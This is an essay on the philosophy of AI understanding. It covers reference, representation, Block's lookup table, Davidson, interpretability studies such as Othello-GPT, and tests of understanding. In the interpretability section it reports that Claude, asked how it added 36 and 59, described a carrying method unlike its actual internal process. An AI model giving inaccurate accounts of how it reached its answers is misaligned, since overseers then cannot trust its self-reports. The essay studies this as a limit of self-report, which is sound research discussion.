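A word can have a meaning without referring to anything, as "unicorn" does, so whether a model's words *refer* is a separate question. A model trained only on text has never seen Paris or touched ice, but people also constantly refer to things they have never encountered. A child who learns the word "electron" from a textbook can ask how heavy electrons are, because other people have used the word in ways that connect it to electrons. In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that the text in a model's training also has a history of this kind, and argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

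Suppose that a machine typing letters at random had, by coincidence, produced exactly the same training text. A network trained on it would give the same answers to every question, but its "Paris" would not refer to Paris, because nobody had used the words in that text to talk about the city. On this account, reference depends on the people who wrote the text. The model need not follow their norms, but its word refers to a thing only if somebody had a practice of using the word for that thing.

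Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this picture of reference, thought that someone who learns a name from others must also intend to use it for the same thing they do. A farmer who calls his pig Napoleon lacks this intention, so he is not referring to the emperor. If a model has no intentions, it may be unable to inherit reference, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that deferring to others cannot replace intentions. One possible reply is that the requirement serves to exclude the farmer, who starts a new use of the name, whereas a model continues the old one.

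Even if that reply works, the inherited reference may belong to the model's words and not to the model. For example, when a recorded announcement gives the time of the train to Leeds, the word "Leeds" refers to the city, but the loudspeaker does not refer to anything.

### States that training has shaped

In "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the lists of numbers that a language model computes could be about things in the world and not only about other words. Their answer, which resembles the theories of Dretske and Shea, is that an inner state can be about something if it carries information about that thing and training preserved it because it carried that information. Text carries information about the world, since people write differently about cold places and hot ones. But when engineers train a model only to predict text, they reward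 it for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. When they train it on human preferences, raters often prefer an answer because it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this can give some of the model's states the function of tracking the world.

This route needs people to supply the text and the feedback, but the model doesn't have to be answerable to them. Raters can train it the way a parent's smile teaches a child to clap, which doesn't require the child to be answerable to the parent.

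It is hard to say what the standard is, as it was for the network whose training pictures included foxes labelled "dog". If the raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model's function may be to match their beliefs rather than the facts. The answer depends on whether matching the beliefs or the facts better explains the model's success, and it may differ from topic to topic. Matching the facts is the better explanation for sums and code, where engineers can check the result directly, but matching the raters' beliefs may be the better one for questions that raters often get wrong. Even a clear answer would show only that a state of the model represents something, as the frog's signal does.

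### Agents that keep a diary

The strongest candidates for having beliefs are programs built around language models, rather than the models alone. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated village created by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. Each inhabitant is a *language agent*, a program that uses a language model to observe, remember and plan. It starts with a short biography in English and records its observations in a file as English sentences. The language model rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

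One inhabitant began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other villagers, asked what they would like to do and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories of belief it had beliefs and desires. If believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true, then a sentence in the agent's file can give it a belief. If having beliefs means being interpretable as a rational agent, the party-planner has them too, since the party is all that its many conversations have in common. On Schwitzgebel's view, it would be a borderline case unless it was conscious.

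None of these theories requires that anyone hold the agent to its word, so if one of them is right, the agent needs no norms to have beliefs. The example also shows why we should attribute the beliefs to the agent rather than to the language model. The same model runs every inhabitant of the village, but before the invitations go out, only one of them expects a party, so the expectation belongs to the agent whose file contains it.

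The four routes lead to different conclusions and rely on other people in different ways:

| Route | Conclusion | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Grindrod, using Millikan | The model's words have meanings | Speakers and hearers who have kept the words in use |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The model's words refer to things | A community whose use connects the words to those things |
| Mollo and Millière | Some of the model's inner states represent the world | Text and feedback during training |
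| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | A language agent has beliefs and desires | Nothing in principle, though people wrote the language of its memories |

None of these conclusions guarantees the next. A printed encyclopedia has meaningful words that refer to things but has no beliefs, and a chimpanzee may have beliefs without any words. None of the four conclusions shows that a model is committed to what it outputs, so Brandom could accept the first two and still deny that the model believes anything.

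If the engineers had installed a language model in the rover before they lost contact, its borrowed content could differ from its home-grown content. Suppose the rover keeps a log in English and writes "ice" whenever its map enters the state that leads it to dig, but its scoop cannot distinguish frozen water from frozen ammonia, and it has only ever collected ammonia. On Dretske's or Shea's theory, the map would represent something like frozen stuff that the rover can collect, so the map would be correct even though the log would be false. The rover's word "ice" would still mean frozen water because people far away use it that way, even if nobody on the planet could hold the rover to that meaning.

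## How much can behaviour show about whether an AI understands?

If the rover could radio its log home, the engineers would read "ice" and think of frozen water. They could not learn from the log that the scoop had only ever collected ammonia. They would need more than the rover's words to work out what its map represented, and what else they needed would depend on their theory of content.

On a causal or teleosemantic theory, observers would have to know what the rover had encountered and what its training had rewarded. Functionalists would want to know how the map interacted with the rover's other states. On a social theory, observers should ask whether anyone treats the rover as answerable for its log, though Brandom himself accepts open-ended conversation as a good enough test of whether a machine can talk.

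A test score can be evidence of understanding, but understanding is not the same thing as scoring well. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. If understanding falling objects were just doing well on this test, the program with the table would understand them better. But the formula captures something about falling that the table leaves out. For example, if the table covers only whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, whereas the formula gives about 31 metres.

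### Block's table

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagines that a huge team of programmers has compiled a table of every conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, whatever the other says. The programmers might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

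When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It will reply sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

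In reply to the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, Block argues that a machine that could learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own. But if the table machine makes a pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose chess people will stop admiring once they find out how he does it.

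*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that Block's example should not rely on thinking beings who act out the replies. Block can accept this restriction, because he holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by cosmic accident. It would still do no processing beyond searching for a match. A functionalist can agree that the machine is unintelligent. If someone tells it that the milk has gone off, it will advise against putting the milk in tea, but no state of the machine about milk produces that advice.

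### Why the table's size matters

Block considers the objection that nobody could build such a table. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, then there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

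That is a good reply, but we usually want to know whether a particular chatbot understands us. To answer that, we look for the best explanation of what it does, and we can ignore physically impossible explanations.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a conversation can get before the table becomes too large for the universe to store. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible conversations roughly doubles with each character. After 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of talk, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible conversations. That is more than the number of bits the universe could store, even on a very generous estimate. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table for a five-minute conversation would still be too large.

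A judge can try only a few of these conversations, but a random sample can help the judge estimate how the machine would do in the rest. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in at least three quarters of *k* randomly chosen tests. According to Shieber, a machine that could handle only half of all possible conversations would do this well with a probability of less than e^(−*k*/16). This upper limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and less than 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000 tests.

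Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosive search through possibilities. Block answered that this concedes his point, since it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. Block is right that the definition needs this condition, but Shieber shows that behaviour can give us overwhelming evidence that a machine meets it.

This evidence rules out a complete table, but not a smaller one combined with some tricks. Block suggests that such a hybrid might do as well as most people, since people misread questions and get bored. Examiners also tend to ask the sort of thing that examiners have asked before, rather than choosing at random from everything anyone could say, and the answers may be in a language model's training text.

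Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose that we start by assuming that a language model merely retrieves stored answers, and then look for evidence against this. They conclude that language models can copy long passages but can also combine patterns in new ways. Questions that nobody has answered before provide the best evidence against mere retrieval, because there is no existing answer for the model to have stored.

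### Davidson on Turing's test

Donald Davidson also thought Turing's test was inadequate. In "Turing's Test" (1990), he wants the judge to see more of what happens outside the machine, whereas Block wants to know more about what happens inside it.

Suppose a machine types excellent English about dogs. Someone who understands English must be responsible, but it might be a programmer who gave the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The machine would then mean nothing by its sentences, even though they have a meaning. To find out whether the machine means anything by them, a judge has to watch how it responds to actual dogs.

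A machine may not understand the word "dog" even if engineers give it a camera and a program that produces "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view. Davidson borrows an example from Hilary Putnam about someone who learned the word "dog" from *cogs*, creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When he meets his first dog and says "dog", he makes a mistake, because his word applies to cogs. Nobody could discover the mistake from what he is now disposed to say. Davidson concludes that thought and meaning require the right kind of history. We can usually guess a person's history, but we may have to observe a machine for a long time to learn its history.

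Block and Davidson would each exclude some machines that the other might not. A machine with no senses could reason in complicated ways, and so avoid Block's objection, without meeting Davidson's requirements. Block also extends his argument to a robot that looks up a response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds. This robot would respond perfectly to dogs, so Davidson could exclude it only because it had never learned anything.

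Davidson's argument is most convincing for words like "dog", which refer to things we can perceive. Nobody has physical contact with prime numbers, so if a machine reasons well about them, its lack of contact is no reason to deny that it understands. A language model also has indirect contact with dogs through the people who wrote its training text. Davidson would probably have thought this insufficient, because he wanted the judge and the machine to respond to the same dogs.

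### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can follow Block's advice by looking inside a network. An influential early example is Othello-GPT, the network that learned to predict legal moves in a board game. Othello is a good test because nobody can read the position directly from a list of moves. Each move turns over any enemy discs trapped between two of the player's own, so the same disc may change colour many times.

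Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of squares. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised the games, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which make up a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

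They then trained small networks as probes to predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the network was using the information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted an error for each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included.

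| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One that could occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One that could never occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The impossible boards are the most impressive part of this result. No game in the training data could have included them, so the network cannot have remembered which moves went with them.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made equally successful edits to the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activity. But they also found that from about the middle of a game, the network often worked out the legal moves before it had the whole board right. It may use shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the board representation still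 changed its moves at that stage, so it apparently uses both the board and shortcuts.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, suggests that the network works out the state of the board from many separate rules, each covering a small area. This method is less elegant, but a person might also keep track of a board by rules of thumb. On a functional theory, it matters that the resulting state guides the moves, however the network produces it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven different language models trained on the game also learned the layout of the board.

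It would still be an exaggeration to say that Othello-GPT understands Othello. It learned from random moves and does not aim to win. Davidson could add that it has never had contact with a disc or a board, so its states may only be about patterns in lists of moves.

### Planning a rhyme

Similar experiments have been done on language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added one for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". As in the Sokoban study, editing the plan changed both the goal and the steps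 leading to it.

Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model's answer, "Austin", depended partly on an internal pattern for Texas, which the question had not mentioned. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model combined two facts instead of retrieving a stored answer to the whole question.

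A third experiment shows why researchers cannot just ask a model how it thinks. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence about the process behind an answer. The mismatch does not show that Claude doesn't understand addition, because people also give wrong explanations of how they do things.

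These methods have limits. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Chen and colleagues also point out that encoding something internally is not enough for understanding it. We might hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if her brain encoded it but she kept misapplying it.

### Successes that mislead

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked language models to define concepts and then use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise examples or produce their own. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a blank in a poem with a word that did not fit the scheme, and then acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

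On their explanation, a short exam can show that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If everyone who gets a few key questions right also gets the others right, there is no need to ask the others. But a model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, and then its correct answers to the key questions are much weaker evidence that it understands.

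Good predictions can also mislead. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them very accurately. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have been easy to adapt to predict the forces on the planets. But the forces this one predicted did not fit Newton's law, and the law that best described them changed with the set of solar systems used. Chen and colleagues mention a similar network that predicted taxi routes well, even though the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

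The network was trained only on orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about large language models, which can state Newton's law and apply it to new problems. But it does show that many different inner processes can produce accurate predictions in one task. The researchers also found that networks tested on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This fits the view that Othello-GPT represents the board well enough for its task, but perhaps no better.

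In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google looked for failures on questions that people find easy. They built a test of 544 questions, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and conceal its worst.

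### Would people pass the same tests?

A fall from 97% to 86% sounds like evidence that the models did not really understand some of the questions they had answered correctly. But occasional slips could produce the same fall. If someone has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, and her slips are independent of one another, the chance that she will be right five times in a row is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

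A tired clerk who misreads one form in 33 would do about as badly, and we wouldn't conclude that he didn't understand the forms. But if a model fails whenever a question mentions a left hand instead of a right, its mistakes aren't random and probably reveal something about what it has learned. To tell the difference, researchers need to see which answers change and why, not just how many. They should also apply the same rule to people. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and someone who misjudges where two lines cross may still understand what crossing is.

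People would also fail some versions of the other tests. Psychology students can define a bias and fall for it soon afterwards. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits long before Newton explained them, yet Kepler plainly had beliefs about planets. A taxi driver's mental map may show a curved street as straight. Chen and colleagues quote Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for comparing machines with an idealised human who never makes such mistakes.

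The errors that count most against a model's understanding are those in which it accepts a correction and then reasons as it did before. A student who falls for a bias will often see her mistake when someone points it out, and then avoid it in similar cases for a while. A functionalist should care more about a model's failure to do this than about its first mistake, because beliefs are supposed to affect what a thinker concludes next.

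### From a right answer to a belief

Suppose a clinic uses an agent built on a language model to keep track of its supplies. The agent reads notes from the staff, answers their questions and directs a delivery robot. The clinic stores its supplies in a cupboard, a fridge, a drawer and a safe. A nurse writes that Ana has moved the insulin from the cupboard to the fridge. When a doctor asks where the insulin is, the agent replies, "In the fridge."

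A random guess would be right a quarter of the time, so the correct answer, "fridge", quadruples the odds that the agent is keeping track of the insulin rather than guessing. But the agent may simply be naming the last place anyone has mentioned. That rule also gives "fridge", so the answer is no evidence against it.

**Transfer to new cases.** The staff therefore write 20 new notes for which the rule gives the wrong answer. In one, Ana puts the insulin in the fridge and then puts some bandages in the drawer. In another, she changes her mind and takes the insulin back. If the agent gets all 20 right, it is not using the rule, and it is very unlikely to be guessing, since a guesser would get them all right less than once in a trillion tries. It might still be using a better shortcut. We also don't yet know whether it keeps a lasting record of where the insulin is or works out each answer from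 the notes when someone asks.

**An edit that changes the answer.** Researchers now find a pattern in the agent's activity that tends to occur when the insulin is in the fridge, and replace it with the pattern for the cupboard. The agent says "In the cupboard". This shows that the pattern affects the answer, but the edit may only make the agent more likely to produce the word "cupboard". A better test is whether the agent's other behaviour changes to fit the new location. It should send the robot to the cupboard when a patient needs insulin, and warn the staff that the insulin is getting warm. What it says and does about the bandages should stay the same, and random edits of the same size should not have these effects.

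If the agent passes, the pattern works much like a belief about where the insulin is. It could still be about what is written in the notes, since the notes have matched the insulin's location so far. To find out which, the staff could give the agent a camera and let it see an empty fridge when the latest note lists the insulin as being there. If the agent stops sending the robot to the fridge and asks who took the insulin, its record tracks where the insulin is and not just what is written in the notes.

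Lewis's theory would now strongly support saying that the agent believes the insulin is missing, because the state has the right sort of causes and combines with different goals to produce sensible actions. Schwitzgebel would want to know whether the agent was conscious before calling this a belief in the full sense. For Dretske or Shea, the state's history also matters. If the agent came to rely on the state because doing so led to successful deliveries, the state probably has the function of tracking insulin. If the agent learned only to continue text, the state's function may be to track what people write, even though it now helps the agent find insulin.

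Brandom would ask whether the agent had made a claim that it could defend or withdraw. The staff could test part of this by asking how it knows that the insulin is missing, and by checking whether it cancels the robot's trip when it withdraws the claim. But if its mistake ruins a week's supply of insulin, the staff may hold the agent responsible for what it told them, or treat the mistake as an equipment fault and blame the installer. We couldn't find out which they will do by experimenting further on the agent.
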